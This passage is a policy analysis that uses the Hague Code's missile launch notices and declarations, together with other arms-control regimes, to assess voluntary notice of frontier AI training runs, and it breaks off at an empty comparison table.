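# Voluntary notice of frontier AI training runs: what the Hague Code on ballistic missiles predicts

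## The Hague Code and the idea of applying it to AI

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (the Hague Code) is a voluntary agreement that 93 states adopted in The Hague in November 2002. A ballistic missile is a rocket weapon that burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts along an arc to its target. The largest can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. States that join the Code, called subscribing states, promise to show restraint with ballistic missiles, to tell one another before they launch a missile or a space rocket, and to share a statement of their missile policy every year. The Code is not a treaty, and no inspector checks what they report.

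People who work on AI policy have proposed a similar kind of notice, which a company or its government would give before the company trains or releases one of the most capable AI models. No published work appears to apply the Code to that idea at length. The nearest comparisons come from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers how states could verify rules on training with industrial quantities of specialised chips, and Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, takes the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as models. Because the Code has no inspectors, unlike those nuclear arrangements, it is the closer precedent for unenforced promises of notice, but the comparison has to draw on separate literatures on missiles and AI.

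### Why export controls were not enough

In 1987 the G7 countries agreed to restrict exports of missile technology through the Missile Technology Control Regime. Until then they had been an important source of parts and know-how for other countries' missiles, mostly unintentionally. *Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct* (Van Diepen, 2022) credits the regime with helping to end Argentina's Condor missile program in 1990 and with contributing to Brazil's decision in 1995 to give up military ballistic missiles. Van Diepen oversaw missile non-proliferation policy at the US State Department from 1991 to 2006, so he is well informed but also has a stake in how the regime is judged.

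The controls reached only the countries that had agreed to them. North Korea obtained Soviet-built Scud missiles from Egypt, learned to copy them, then sold the means to produce them to Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and Syria. China sold intermediate-range missiles to Saudi Arabia and revived a Pakistani programme that had stagnated after 1987. By the mid-1990s, according to Van Diepen, the countries whose programmes most worried the regime's members were buying from suppliers outside the regime and trying to make the key parts at home.

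In August 1998, North Korea fired a Taepo Dong-1 rocket over Japan. The US Congress responded in May 1999 by ordering a national missile defence. A month later the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, proposed a global control system for missiles as an alternative to such defences. Several European governments wanted states to announce their launches and disclose more about the missiles they held, and Britain suggested a code of conduct. US officials had long thought such ideas unrealistic, but around mid-1999 they stopped opposing them and helped to combine them into one draft centred on the British proposal.

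The export-control countries agreed a first text among themselves in October 2000, then opened the talks to everyone else. Eighty-six countries came to a meeting in Paris in February 2002 and 96 to another in Madrid that June. The first discussions emphasised incentives for countries that gave up ballistic missiles. The drafters cut these down to a vague line about co-operation, because a government with a suspect programme might have joined to collect them. The final code was mostly about restraint and openness, and countries that joined got little in return.

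### What subscribing states promise

*Key documents about the HCoC*, a page from the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique, the French research institute that runs European Union outreach for the Code, gives the Code's short text in full. Subscribing states resolve to exercise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce their holdings where possible. They agree not to help the missile programmes of countries that may be seeking such weapons in breach of their treaty obligations. They send a pre-launch notification before launching a missile or a space rocket, with the type of vehicle, the time window, the launch area and the direction. They also file an annual declaration that outlines their missile and space-launch policies and gives the number of launches in the past year.

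Some of these promises would be much easier to check than others. Whether a notification arrived before a launch is a matter of fact, but the restraint clause sets no number of missiles that would count as a breach. The annual declaration falls in between, because each state decides how much detail is enough. Van Diepen explains that the drafters asked for "policies" rather than "programmes" so that countries without missiles would have something to declare. Kerr's report on the launching conference, *Code of Conduct Aims to Stop Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, already cites criticism of the Code's looseness. Richard Speier, a former US defence official, objected that it left out cruise missiles and never defined which ballistic missiles count as able to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

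Diplomats call agreements like the Hague Code politically binding. Governments make the promise in public and can expect other governments to complain if they break it, but the promise has no legal force. *Hague Code of Conduct (HCOC)*, a reference page from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), notes that the Code has no inspection system or sanctions. At the Code's launch, John Bolton, then the US undersecretary of state for arms control, said in a statement that the United States reserved the right to launch without notice in wartime, an exception that does not appear in the Code's text.

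The drafters chose a politically binding code because a treaty would have needed formal verification measures, which are hard to negotiate, and ratification, which is hard to obtain. They had also seen more ambitious proposals fail. In 1987 Soviet officials suggested a worldwide version of the treaty that eliminated US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The first Bush administration later rejected the idea, in part because it doubted that anyone could verify compliance. Canada proposed a global ban on medium-range missiles in the 1990s and found no support among its partners. The Code took three years from the first full discussion to the signing ceremony. Its drafters achieved that speed by leaving out a verification body, an organisation with the right and the means to check whether declarations are true. The text mentions only a possible future mechanism for the "voluntary resolution"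 of questions about what states have declared.

The Code has no secretariat of its own. The Austrian foreign ministry in Vienna handles its administration as the Immediate Central Contact. Subscribing states upload their notifications and declarations to an online platform, where the other subscribing states can read them. Austria manages the platform, according to the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique. It also receives the diplomatic note by which a new state joins. Austria passes documents on, and the Code does not ask it to judge them. The subscribing states meet every year, most recently in May 2026. The European Union's *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting* (2026) notes that they develop the Code by consensus, so any state present can block a change.

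Membership has grown from the original 93 states to 145. A US State Department page, *Hague Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)*, gives 128 for February 2008, and NTI records Qatar as the 145th subscribing state in March 2024. The heading of NTI's page gives 146, but the page names no 146th state. Forty-one governments used 145 in August 2026 in the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), which the Finnish Foreign Ministry published, and the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique has announced no newer member in its news about the Code.

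The total of 145 states is less impressive than it looks. Joining is free, and the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Welcome Package for Outreach Events 2023-2025* says that the only regular duty for states without missile programmes is to submit a standard form once a year. Members include Andorra, Tuvalu and the Holy See, which have no launches to announce. China, North Korea and Pakistan do have such launches but have not joined.

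### What a training run is

Each AI model discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that computers adjust little by little until the model performs well. A training run is the computing job, or linked series of jobs, that makes these adjustments. It usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, often combined with images and other material. In post-training, developers train it further on worked examples, ratings of its answers and problems with checkable solutions, so that it follows instructions and carries out tasks.

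The usual measure of a training run's size is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Belfield puts GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4, from 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. A single chip doing a thousand trillion operations per second without a pause would need more than 600 years to complete GPT-4's training. Developers therefore spread the work over many thousands of chips. Even then, Belfield writes, the most capable systems take months to train and take up a large part of a company's computing power. Frontier developers are the companies and state bodies that train the most capable models of their time.

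Regulators like to use compute because a developer can estimate it before training, while a model's capabilities often become clear only after training, or even after customers have begun to use it. Several governments have therefore written compute thresholds into their rules. A duty applies when training compute exceeds the threshold, which serves as a rough proxy for capability and risk.

After training a model, a developer may first use it inside the company to write software or run experiments, for as long as it likes. Release comes when the developer offers the model to customers or publishes it. The comparison with missiles becomes less exact here, because a launch is a single event, while a model passes through several stages at which someone might owe notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on large pre-training runs, but allows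 that states may later need to co-ordinate on post-training and on inference, the running of a trained model. This report distinguishes two kinds of notice. A training notice tells a government or another recipient that a large training run is planned or under way. A release notice comes before the model reaches customers or the public, and may take the form of early access to the model.

A release notice alone would miss anything that happens before release, such as theft of the model. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to know where development stands before anyone builds systems that can automate AI research. A developer could use such a system for a long time without selling it.

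### Why governments might want notice

The plainest reason for advance notice is that it gives governments time to prepare. Belfield writes that, until recently, governments learned of a new cutting-edge model when its developer announced it, unless the company had chosen to tell them earlier. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) describes states learning of powerful models from a corporate blog post, and warns that governments that are always behind may end up overreacting and restricting the wrong things. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), adds that public information was becoming scarcer as models grew more powerful. For example, it notes that with GPT-4, OpenAI stopped disclosing the compute and design details that laboratories had previously published with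 large new models.

Notice also gives testers time to prepare. Government institutes and outside specialists who probe models for dangerous abilities have to build tests, find people with the right expertise and arrange access. If they first hear of a model on the day of its release, they do that work while the public is already using it.

The third purpose is to keep one state from misreading another, and the missile and AI cases differ more on this than the shared vocabulary suggests. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, describe pre-launch notification as a signal that a launch is a test and not an attack. Officials who see an unexplained long-range missile have minutes to decide what it is, and a message sent the day before can identify it as a test. Nakamitsu (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, likewise credits the Code's voluntary measures with lowering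 the risk of misinterpretation in the speech *Annual meeting of subscribing States to the Hague Code of Conduct*. Nakamitsu also said that an advisory board was looking at new measures like these for emerging technologies.

Over months, a government might misjudge the purpose or progress of a rival's AI work, though it would not mistake a training run for an attack, as it might a missile launch. If it suspected a secret project far ahead of its own, it might rush its own work or take hostile steps against the other side. That is plausible, but proposals for AI diplomacy have mostly dealt with other dangers. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of a workshop that OpenAI and a Berkeley research group hosted, raises the concern that states cannot signal clearly to one another when they are unsure how an algorithm will behave. *Establishing a U.S.-China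 AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents, after something has gone wrong. A training notice could even do harm if news of a record-breaking run made a rival speed up. The argument that training notices would help with preparation and testing is stronger than the argument that they would calm relations between powers.

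Under the Code, states notify other states, whereas in most AI proposals a company notifies its own government, which may have good reasons to keep the information to itself. A true counterpart to the Code would also need governments to share at least part of what their companies tell them with other states.

Under an AI version of the Code, governments and developers would promise advance notice of training runs and a yearly declaration, and nobody would have the power to check. The Code's record since 2002 offers evidence on how often states keep such promises, how much they disclose and who stays away. How much of that evidence carries over to AI depends on which of the Code's results depend on others being able to see a launch. A government that fires a long-range missile without notice has to assume that somebody will detect it. Belfield stresses that frontier AI depends on "huge, visible,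 expensive infrastructure", and a large data centre is indeed hard to hide, but it looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. If states announce launches mainly because they expect others to be watching, a similar promise about training runs would be a good deal weaker. More of the Code's record would apply to AI if states announce launches because giving notice is easy and spares them trouble with their neighbours.

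## How states give notice of a missile launch

With satellites and radars, a government can detect a rocket launch on the other side of the world, but it can tell much less about the reason for it. Maitre (2023), in *The HCoC and Strategic Risk Reduction*, writes that the United States and Russia can track a missile from launch to impact and still find it hard to tell a test from a civilian space launch or an attack. A pre-launch notification is a short document that explains the launch. It helps only if one country's planners get it to another country's warning staff before the rocket flies.

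### From sender to warning officer

Suppose the US Air Force plans to test-fire an intercontinental ballistic missile from California over the Pacific. The Air Force knows the date and flight path, but the State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center sends the notice. The Code does not specify which part of a government should write or send notices, so other states may arrange this differently.

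Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, trace the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center to a working group started by the US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner. In 1983 the group urged Washington and Moscow to set up centres that would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident. The two governments agreed in 1987 to open one each, mainly to exchange messages. According to the US State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, American watch officers work in three eight-hour shifts and follow written procedures, and a Russian speaker must always be on duty. The department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* lists six working languages and names the Hague Code's administrators among the office's correspondents. Gamberini (2024), in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, reports that the office now exchanges messages about international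 cyber incidents as well as missiles.

Maitre lists seven fields in the notice: a reference number, the general class of the rocket, the launch area, the planned launch window, the planned direction, whether the sender plans one launch or several, and a space for additional information. For the imagined test, the class would be "intercontinental ballistic missile". The sender does not have to give the missile's model, what it carries, the purpose of the flight or where the missile will come down.

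The notice then goes onto the Code's restricted website. The European Union paid for the site, which dates from 2011, according to the Austrian Foreign Ministry's *HCOC*. *The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022) says the site made filing notifications much easier and that an overhaul in 2021 simplified it further. Tuvalu has the same access to the notice as Russia, and Maitre considers this wide distribution an advantage over agreements between two countries. The subscribing states keep what they exchange confidential, so the public does not see the notice.

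China has not joined the Code, so it would not see a notice sent through it. The United States can notify Beijing separately, as it did before a Minuteman missile test in November 2024 (Maloney 2024, *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China*). It would also notify Russia under an older agreement between the two countries. Pilots and ships' crews would receive public warnings to keep out of certain areas at certain times. Alberque and colleagues point out that these warnings do not identify the hazard, so readers may not learn that it is a missile test.

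Each receiving country still has to pass the notice to the people who watch its radar and satellite data. They probably use it to check whether a launch they detect matches the announced area, time window, direction and class of rocket. If everything matches, the launch is probably the announced test. If the missile leaves from somewhere else or turns in a different direction, they can't make that assumption, even if the notice was honest.

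Maloney cites expert estimates that the US warning system would have about two minutes to judge whether an attack was real and serious enough to advise the president on a nuclear response. That is too little time to check with a foreign ministry, so the notice has to have arrived already. Maloney writes that in 1980 the Soviet Union test-fired four missiles from submarines. The US system projected that one was heading for the United States, and officials held an emergency conference to assess the threat.

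### The agreements of 1988 and 2005

At the time of that scare, a 1971 agreement required each superpower to announce a missile launch only if the missile would leave that country's territory in the direction of the other. A treaty signed in 1979 would have widened this duty somewhat, but President Jimmy Carter withdrew it from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In the 1980s, negotiators discussed launch notices as part of a much larger treaty on nuclear arsenals. According to Alberque and colleagues, the two sides took the subject out of those talks in mid-May 1988 and signed a separate agreement by the end of the month.

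That agreement, *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988), has six short articles. Each side must give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range missile in any direction from land or from a submarine. The notice must state the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact, and it goes from one risk reduction centre to the other. It stays valid for four days, counting from the planned date. The sender does not have to send another message if it cancels the launch or postpones it within those four days.

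To keep a submarine's position secret, the drafters let the sender name only a sea or bay, or a quarter of an ocean, as the launch area. The sender must give geographic coordinates for the impact area but decides how large to make it. These coordinates are still useful to a warning officer whose system can project where a missile will land, because the officer can check the projection against the announced area. A compass direction would rule out far fewer targets.

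India and Pakistan reached their own agreement in October 2005. Both had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and in a memorandum signed at Lahore the following February they agreed to negotiate a deal on notifying each other of missile tests. The terms, as Alberque and colleagues describe them, differ from the US-Soviet ones. The testing country must give at least 72 hours' notice before the start of a five-day launch window. Notice goes through foreign ministries and high commissions (the equivalent of embassies between Commonwealth countries), and the testing country must also warn pilots and sailors publicly. Launch sites must be at least 40 kilometres from the border and from the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. A test missile may not cross either line, fly within 40 kilometres of it or land within 75 kilometres of it.

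These distance rules let a Pakistani or Indian officer check a launch against the agreement even if no notice arrives. A missile on course to cross the border violates the agreement even if the launching state announced it days before.

The 2005 agreement does not cover cruise missiles, which fly under power through the atmosphere, or missiles fired from submerged submarines. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. India had no duty to announce cruise missile tests, and it could not have given advance notice of an accident. A quick message afterwards might have helped, but according to Alberque and colleagues, India did not use its hotlines and took 48 hours to acknowledge the launch.

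| | Hague Code (2002) | United States and Soviet Union (1988) | India and Pakistan (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | None | 24 hours | 72 hours before the window opens |
| Period covered | A window that the sender chooses | Four days from the planned date | Five days |
| Rockets covered | Ballistic missiles and space rockets, without firm definitions | Long-range missiles launched from land or submarines | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, except those from submerged submarines |
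| Place of impact | Not requested; direction only | Coordinates of the impact area | At least 75 km from the border |
| Channel | Restricted website that Austria manages | Risk reduction centres | Foreign ministries and high commissions |
| Recipients | All subscribing states | The other party | The other party |

A day's notice is enough for a missile launch because the recipient's warning staff have almost nothing to prepare and only need to know what to expect. Older arms control agreements gave more notice of other activities: ten days for tests of anti-missile interceptors under a 1972 treaty, and 14 days for a major exercise with heavy bombers under a 1989 agreement. A notice can also come too early to be much use. A memorandum that the United States and Russia signed in 2000 but never put into effect would have barred notices more than 30 days before the launch window. Notice of AI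 training would have to arrive much earlier than a day before to give testers time to prepare.

### What the Code leaves open

Unlike the agreements of 1988 and 2005, the Code covers space rockets, but it is looser on almost everything else. The text that the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique reproduces lists what notices "should include" but sets no deadline. A message sent an hour before launch would comply, though it might reach a warning centre too late. The only general standard is that states should provide an "appropriate and sufficient degree of detail", which each state judges for itself.

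The subscribing states also have not agreed on which rocket launches require notice. Maitre reports that some do not announce launches of missiles with ranges below 500 kilometres. States also differ on whether to announce sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments to high altitude and fall back without entering orbit. Two states could therefore launch the same kind of rocket, and both could maintain that they had kept their promise even if only one sent a notice.

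Some of this vagueness helped the negotiators agree on the text. China wanted the transparency measures to be voluntary for states that had joined. A Danish official told Kerr that the negotiators refused because this would have "watered down the code". The official conceded that the measures were "of a rather general nature", but China did not join.

A Chinese submarine fired a long-range missile into the Pacific on 6 July 2026. AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026) reports a State Department official's complaint that China had told the United States only a few hours ahead and without enough detail. In Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026), a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson presents the same notice as evidence of the armed forces' openness. China had no launch-notice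 agreement with the United States and had not joined the Code, so neither government could point to a deadline that both had accepted. The closest thing to a precedent was China's missile test over the Pacific in September 2024. Maloney writes that China gave the United States and others 24 hours' notice of that test, and a Pentagon spokesperson welcomed the gesture.

In the August 2026 *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, the United States and 40 other governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. They took their list of what a notice should contain almost word for word from the Code. But the Code has no 24-hour rule, so they were asking China to meet a deadline that subscribing states have never formally set for themselves. An obvious fix would be for subscribing states to adopt the 24-hour minimum at one of their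 annual meetings, but that would need consensus.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

Even a notice sent in good time can fail. Maitre writes that on 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators reportedly detected a rocket heading towards Moscow and mistook it for an American missile fired from a submarine. Russian forces went on alert automatically, and officers readied President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, which a Russian president can use to authorise a nuclear strike. The Russians soon worked out that the object was a sounding rocket Norway had launched for scientific research.

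Norway had announced the launch. According to a note in Maitre's paper, the Russian foreign ministry had the information but failed to forward it to the services that needed it. Maitre cites no source for this and hedges the account of what the radar operators saw, so the details deserve some caution. Alberque and colleagues agree that Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American attack. They link the mistake to the collapse of the Russian military after the end of the Soviet Union, and write that it strengthened the case for Washington and Moscow to be more open with each other about launches.

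The 1988 agreement was already in force, but it did not apply to a Norwegian research rocket. American notices to Russia also take a more direct route. They go to a centre inside the Russian defence ministry whose staff handle such messages, whereas Norway's notice depended on diplomats recognising that the military needed to see it.

The Code, adopted seven years later, might not have prevented the mistake either. Subscribing states still differ on whether to announce sounding rockets. Notices on the Code's website reach every member government at once, which would have removed one possible point of failure, but the Code has no provision for recipients to confirm that staff at their warning centres have seen them. Maitre therefore urges states to ensure notices reach offices that can alert others at any hour. A government that received notices of AI training would face the same internal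 problem if, for instance, a trade ministry collected them and the specialists who test models worked elsewhere.

### How much silence reveals

Notices also affect how a warning officer should interpret a launch that nobody announced. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate the size of this effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in every 10,000 launches a country detects is an attack on it and the rest are tests. States announce 95% of the tests, and attackers try to disguise 5% of attacks by sending a false notice. Out of a million detected launches, 100 would be attacks and 999,900 tests, divided as follows:

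| | Tests | Attacks | Chance that a given launch is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a notice | 949,905 | 5 | about 1 in 190,000 |
| Without a notice | 49,995 | 95 | about 1 in 527 |

Bayes' rule gives the second row directly:

P(attack | no notice) = (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0019

Before checking for a notice, the officer should put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000. Finding a notice lowers that chance by a factor of about 19, and finding none raises it by about the same factor. More than 99% of unannounced launches are still harmless, so a missing notice is a good reason to look harder at the other evidence, but treating it as proof of an attack would be a serious mistake.

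Now suppose that senders announce only half of their tests. Unannounced tests become common, so the chance that an unannounced launch is an attack falls to about 1 in 5,260, less than twice the starting figure. The chance that an announced launch is an attack is about 1 in 100,000, still a tenth of the starting figure. A few states can therefore make their own launches less alarming by announcing them, whatever other states do, but an officer can learn something from the absence of a notice only when nearly all senders give notice.

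The example also assumes that attackers rarely send false notices, though they would have an obvious motive to do so. If they sent them for half of their attacks, the chance that a notice concealed an attack would rise to about 1 in 19,000. The contents of a notice limit this deception somewhat, since a notice of a single launch from one test site could not conceal dozens of missiles fired from several places. A notice that allows several launches could conceal more. The India-Pakistan agreement lets a state fire more than one missile in the same window, which Alberque and colleagues consider a weakness because the state could combine a test with a surprise attack.

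A state can give notice of an attack as well as a test. In 2024 Russia notified the United States before it fired its new Oreshnik missile at a target in Ukraine. The notice was true, and it was useful to Washington because it meant that the missile was not aimed at the United States, but it did not reassure the people in the target area.

Notices matter most in a crisis, when attacks are more likely. If 1 in 100 detected launches were an attack and the other figures stayed the same, an unannounced launch would have about a 1 in 6 chance of being an attack, compared with about 1 in 1,900 for an announced launch.

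All these calculations start from a launch that somebody has detected. Without detection, a government that receives no notice cannot tell whether a rival has launched in secret or has not launched, and it cannot find out whether senders announce 95% of their tests or half of them. A government waiting for notices of AI training would often be in that position, unable to tell whether no developer had started a large run or one had started without giving notice.

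## What yearly declarations contain and whether they are true

Each subscribing state promises to declare annually how many missiles and space rockets it launched in the previous year. Other members might use this declaration to detect launches made without notice. If a state had sent six notices and then declared ten launches, they would know that it had given no notice of four.

The Code's wording undermines this check. Under the text reprinted by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in *The International Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2002), states report launches "as declared in conformity with the pre-launch notification mechanism". A state can take this to mean only the launches it announced. Its yearly figure would then be the total of its notices, and a state that announced nothing could report no launches even if it had made some.

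### What goes into a declaration

For ballistic missiles, a state outlines its policy and gives the number of missiles it launched and their generic class, the same broad category it uses in launch notices. It does the same for space rockets and adds its launch sites on land, but it may hold back commercial secrets. The Code mentions missile systems and missile test sites only as examples of what a state could disclose, so a state may leave them out. It also does not have to reveal how many missiles it owns. *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Peitl, 2016), a summary from the Code's Austrian secretariat, lists only a policy outline and a launch count for missiles, and the same two items for space rockets.

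Subscribing states keep their declarations confidential, but an American one has leaked. In March 2008 the US State Department (2008) cabled its declaration for 2007 to American diplomats, who were to give it to the Austrians for distribution. In much of the text, the department argued that missile defences were consistent with the Code and that the promise of restraint did not limit America's right to do what its security required. It also reported that the United States was cutting its force of Minuteman III intercontinental missiles from 500 to 450, and would then have 450 of these and 288 submarine-launched Trident II missiles deployed. The department named about a dozen launch sites, from Florida to an island in the Pacific, and stated that the United States had reported no launches under the Code's notification rules in 2007.

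The declaration left out every American launch. Delta rockets, which the department listed among the country's space launchers, sent NASA's Phoenix lander towards Mars in August 2007 and the Dawn probe towards the asteroid belt in September. Its statement about launches was true only because the United States had sent no notices through the Code. The United States had tied both its notices and its declarations to the notification system it agreed with Russia in 2000, which never came into operation.

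The department took less care over its list of rockets in operation. The list included Conestoga, whose only attempt to reach orbit failed in 1995, and SpaceShipOne, a small suborbital craft that had been in a Washington museum since 2005. These mistakes were harmless because anyone could look up the facts, but several agencies had cleared the text, and apparently none expected a reader to check it.

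Only other subscribing states can read the declarations, which are on the same restricted website as launch notices. Outsiders cannot confirm who has filed. In 2008, University of Toronto researchers searched the Canadian foreign ministry's website for Canada's declarations for 2006 and 2007. They found neither and had to rely on an official's assurance that Canada had filed, according to the G8 Research Group's *2007 Final Compliance Report*.

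If a state filed a false declaration, only other governments could notice, and they might prefer to complain in private. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, notes that the Code has no procedure for judging compliance or settling disputes, though members can consult each other in pairs. There seems to be no publicly known case of a state lying outright in a declaration, but this is weak evidence that states tell the truth, because the declarations are not public.

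### How many states file

Maitre and Meyzonnade write that only about a third of subscribing states filed declarations in 2005, and that more than two thirds did a few years later. They credit two changes that made filing easier. In 2004 the subscribing states introduced the nil form, a short declaration for states with nothing to report, and later officials could complete their declarations online through the restricted website. The increase came mainly from states without missiles.

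The dates fit this explanation only loosely. The nil form already existed in 2005, when about two thirds of states still failed to file, and the website did not open until 2011. Small foreign ministries may just have needed a few years and some reminders to get used to filing.

There is no public figure for the current filing rate. Brockmann and Héau note in *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, a review of the Code's first 20 years for SIPRI's yearbook, that the states do not publish one. Maitre and Meyzonnade call the record of states with missiles or space launchers "perfectly satisfactory" but give no number. They wrote for an institute that the European Union pays to promote the Code. Nakamitsu also gave no figures when she praised the declarations in May 2026.

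An overall filing rate would be of limited use because it gives Tuvalu the same weight as Russia. Brockmann and Héau count at least 27 states that had ballistic missiles in 2022, some of them outside the Code. If every subscribing state with missiles stopped filing and all the others filed, the rate would still be above 80%.

Filing is also easy partly because the states require little of one another. The European Union's *Welcome Package for Outreach Events* assures readers that even states with missile programmes need only "a very limited amount of time" to meet the requirements. A declaration prepared that quickly will not describe a missile programme in much depth.

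### Biological returns and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has a longer record of declarations that nobody checks. The treaty, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no verification body. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, to reduce suspicion about one another's laboratories. A small UN office, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, collects them. Its background paper, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), lists what they now cover: laboratories and biodefence programmes, outbreaks of disease, publication of research, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. A state can tick "nothing to declare" for any form on the cover page, much like the Code's nil form.

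In 2024, 113 states filed yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a record at the time and about 60% of its members. By mid-September 2025, 108 had filed in that year's round. Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *BWC confidence-building measures*, found that no more than half of the members had filed in any year before 2021. Some states don't file because they lack staff and money. At treaty talks in Geneva, Bhutan argued that small states are willing to file but lack the resources, according to CBW Events' report *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). Delegates at the same talks repeated an old disagreement about whether a politically binding promise obliges a state to file at all. The Hague Code's promises are also politically binding.

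Shearer and colleagues, who interviewed 53 diplomats and independent experts in 2023 and early 2024, write that the returns have made no meaningful difference to confidence that states obey the treaty. They blame low participation, doubts about accuracy and the lack of any body to analyse the returns. Members can read all the returns, but it is unclear how many do. The public could read only 31 of the 104 returns Shearer and colleagues counted for 2023.

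Their interviewees described one benefit that has little to do with foreign readers. Officials who compiled a declaration learned which laboratories their own country had, whom to call there and where the country's laws had gaps. A government that had to declare its country's large AI training runs would likewise have to find out who was doing them.

Longer forms might not help. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports broad agreement that the returns lack the detail needed to judge compliance, but it also raises the possibility that states would file less often if they had to supply more. The Hague Code has the same problem, since its nil form attracted more filers by requiring less information.

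The Soviet Union was responsible for the worst known failure of the yearly returns. It took part when they began in 1987 but did not disclose that it was developing biological weapons. It had helped to negotiate the treaty banning them, and around the same time its leaders approved a large expansion of their weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian developer of vaccines and drugs and, by most estimates, employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

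Other governments learned the truth from sources other than the returns. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues later mapped the victims and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. In its return for 1992, Russia admitted that the offensive programme had lasted until March of that year, 17 years after the treaty took effect. The US government has long maintained that even this account was incomplete.

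Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have since tried to add the checks that its founders left out, with little success. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol collapsed in 2001. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a consensus in February 2026 that another working group should study verification. A conference in 2027 would set up that group. Six months later, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates were still arguing about the words "legally-binding". Any one government can block the result, as it can under the Hague Code.

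### Chemical declarations and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes declarations a legal duty. For example, a company that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year must report this to its government, because armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War and industry still uses it to make plastics. The government passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors can visit the plant.

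According to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), 83 states had declared relevant activities for 2024 by the end of May 2025, and 69 of them had submitted at least part of their declaration by the March deadline. Another ten had reported that they had nothing to declare, although the treaty does not require such reports. The treaty has 193 members, and most of the others probably had nothing they needed to declare.

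The OPCW's staff also contacted eight states that had declared activities for 2023 but sent nothing for 2024. If all eight still had something to declare, then 83 of 91 states (91%) had filed. This estimate omits any state that has never declared such activities, but outsiders cannot make even a rough estimate like this for the Hague Code.

A legal duty alone did not make states file on time. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2024) shows that 47 states were late with their declarations for 2007, a decade after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. In November 2007 the OPCW's executive council called on members to file on time and told the staff to press them to do so. The number of late states stayed above 30 for another five years, then fell, and was 17 for 2022. The Hague Code has no comparable staff to pursue missing declarations.

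Inspection did not guarantee honesty either. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. In the weapons declaration that each new member must make, which is separate from the yearly declarations about industry, it reported about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients. OPCW specialists soon found chemical traces that did not match the declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly over the following decade. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said the weapons programme might have involved more than 100 sites, several times as many as Assad's officials had declared.

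Assad's government never gave the inspectors a full account, but within about two years they had physical evidence that the account it had given was incomplete. In the Soviet case, other governments had no right to take samples at Sverdlovsk and waited more than a decade for an admission.

| | Hague Code | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
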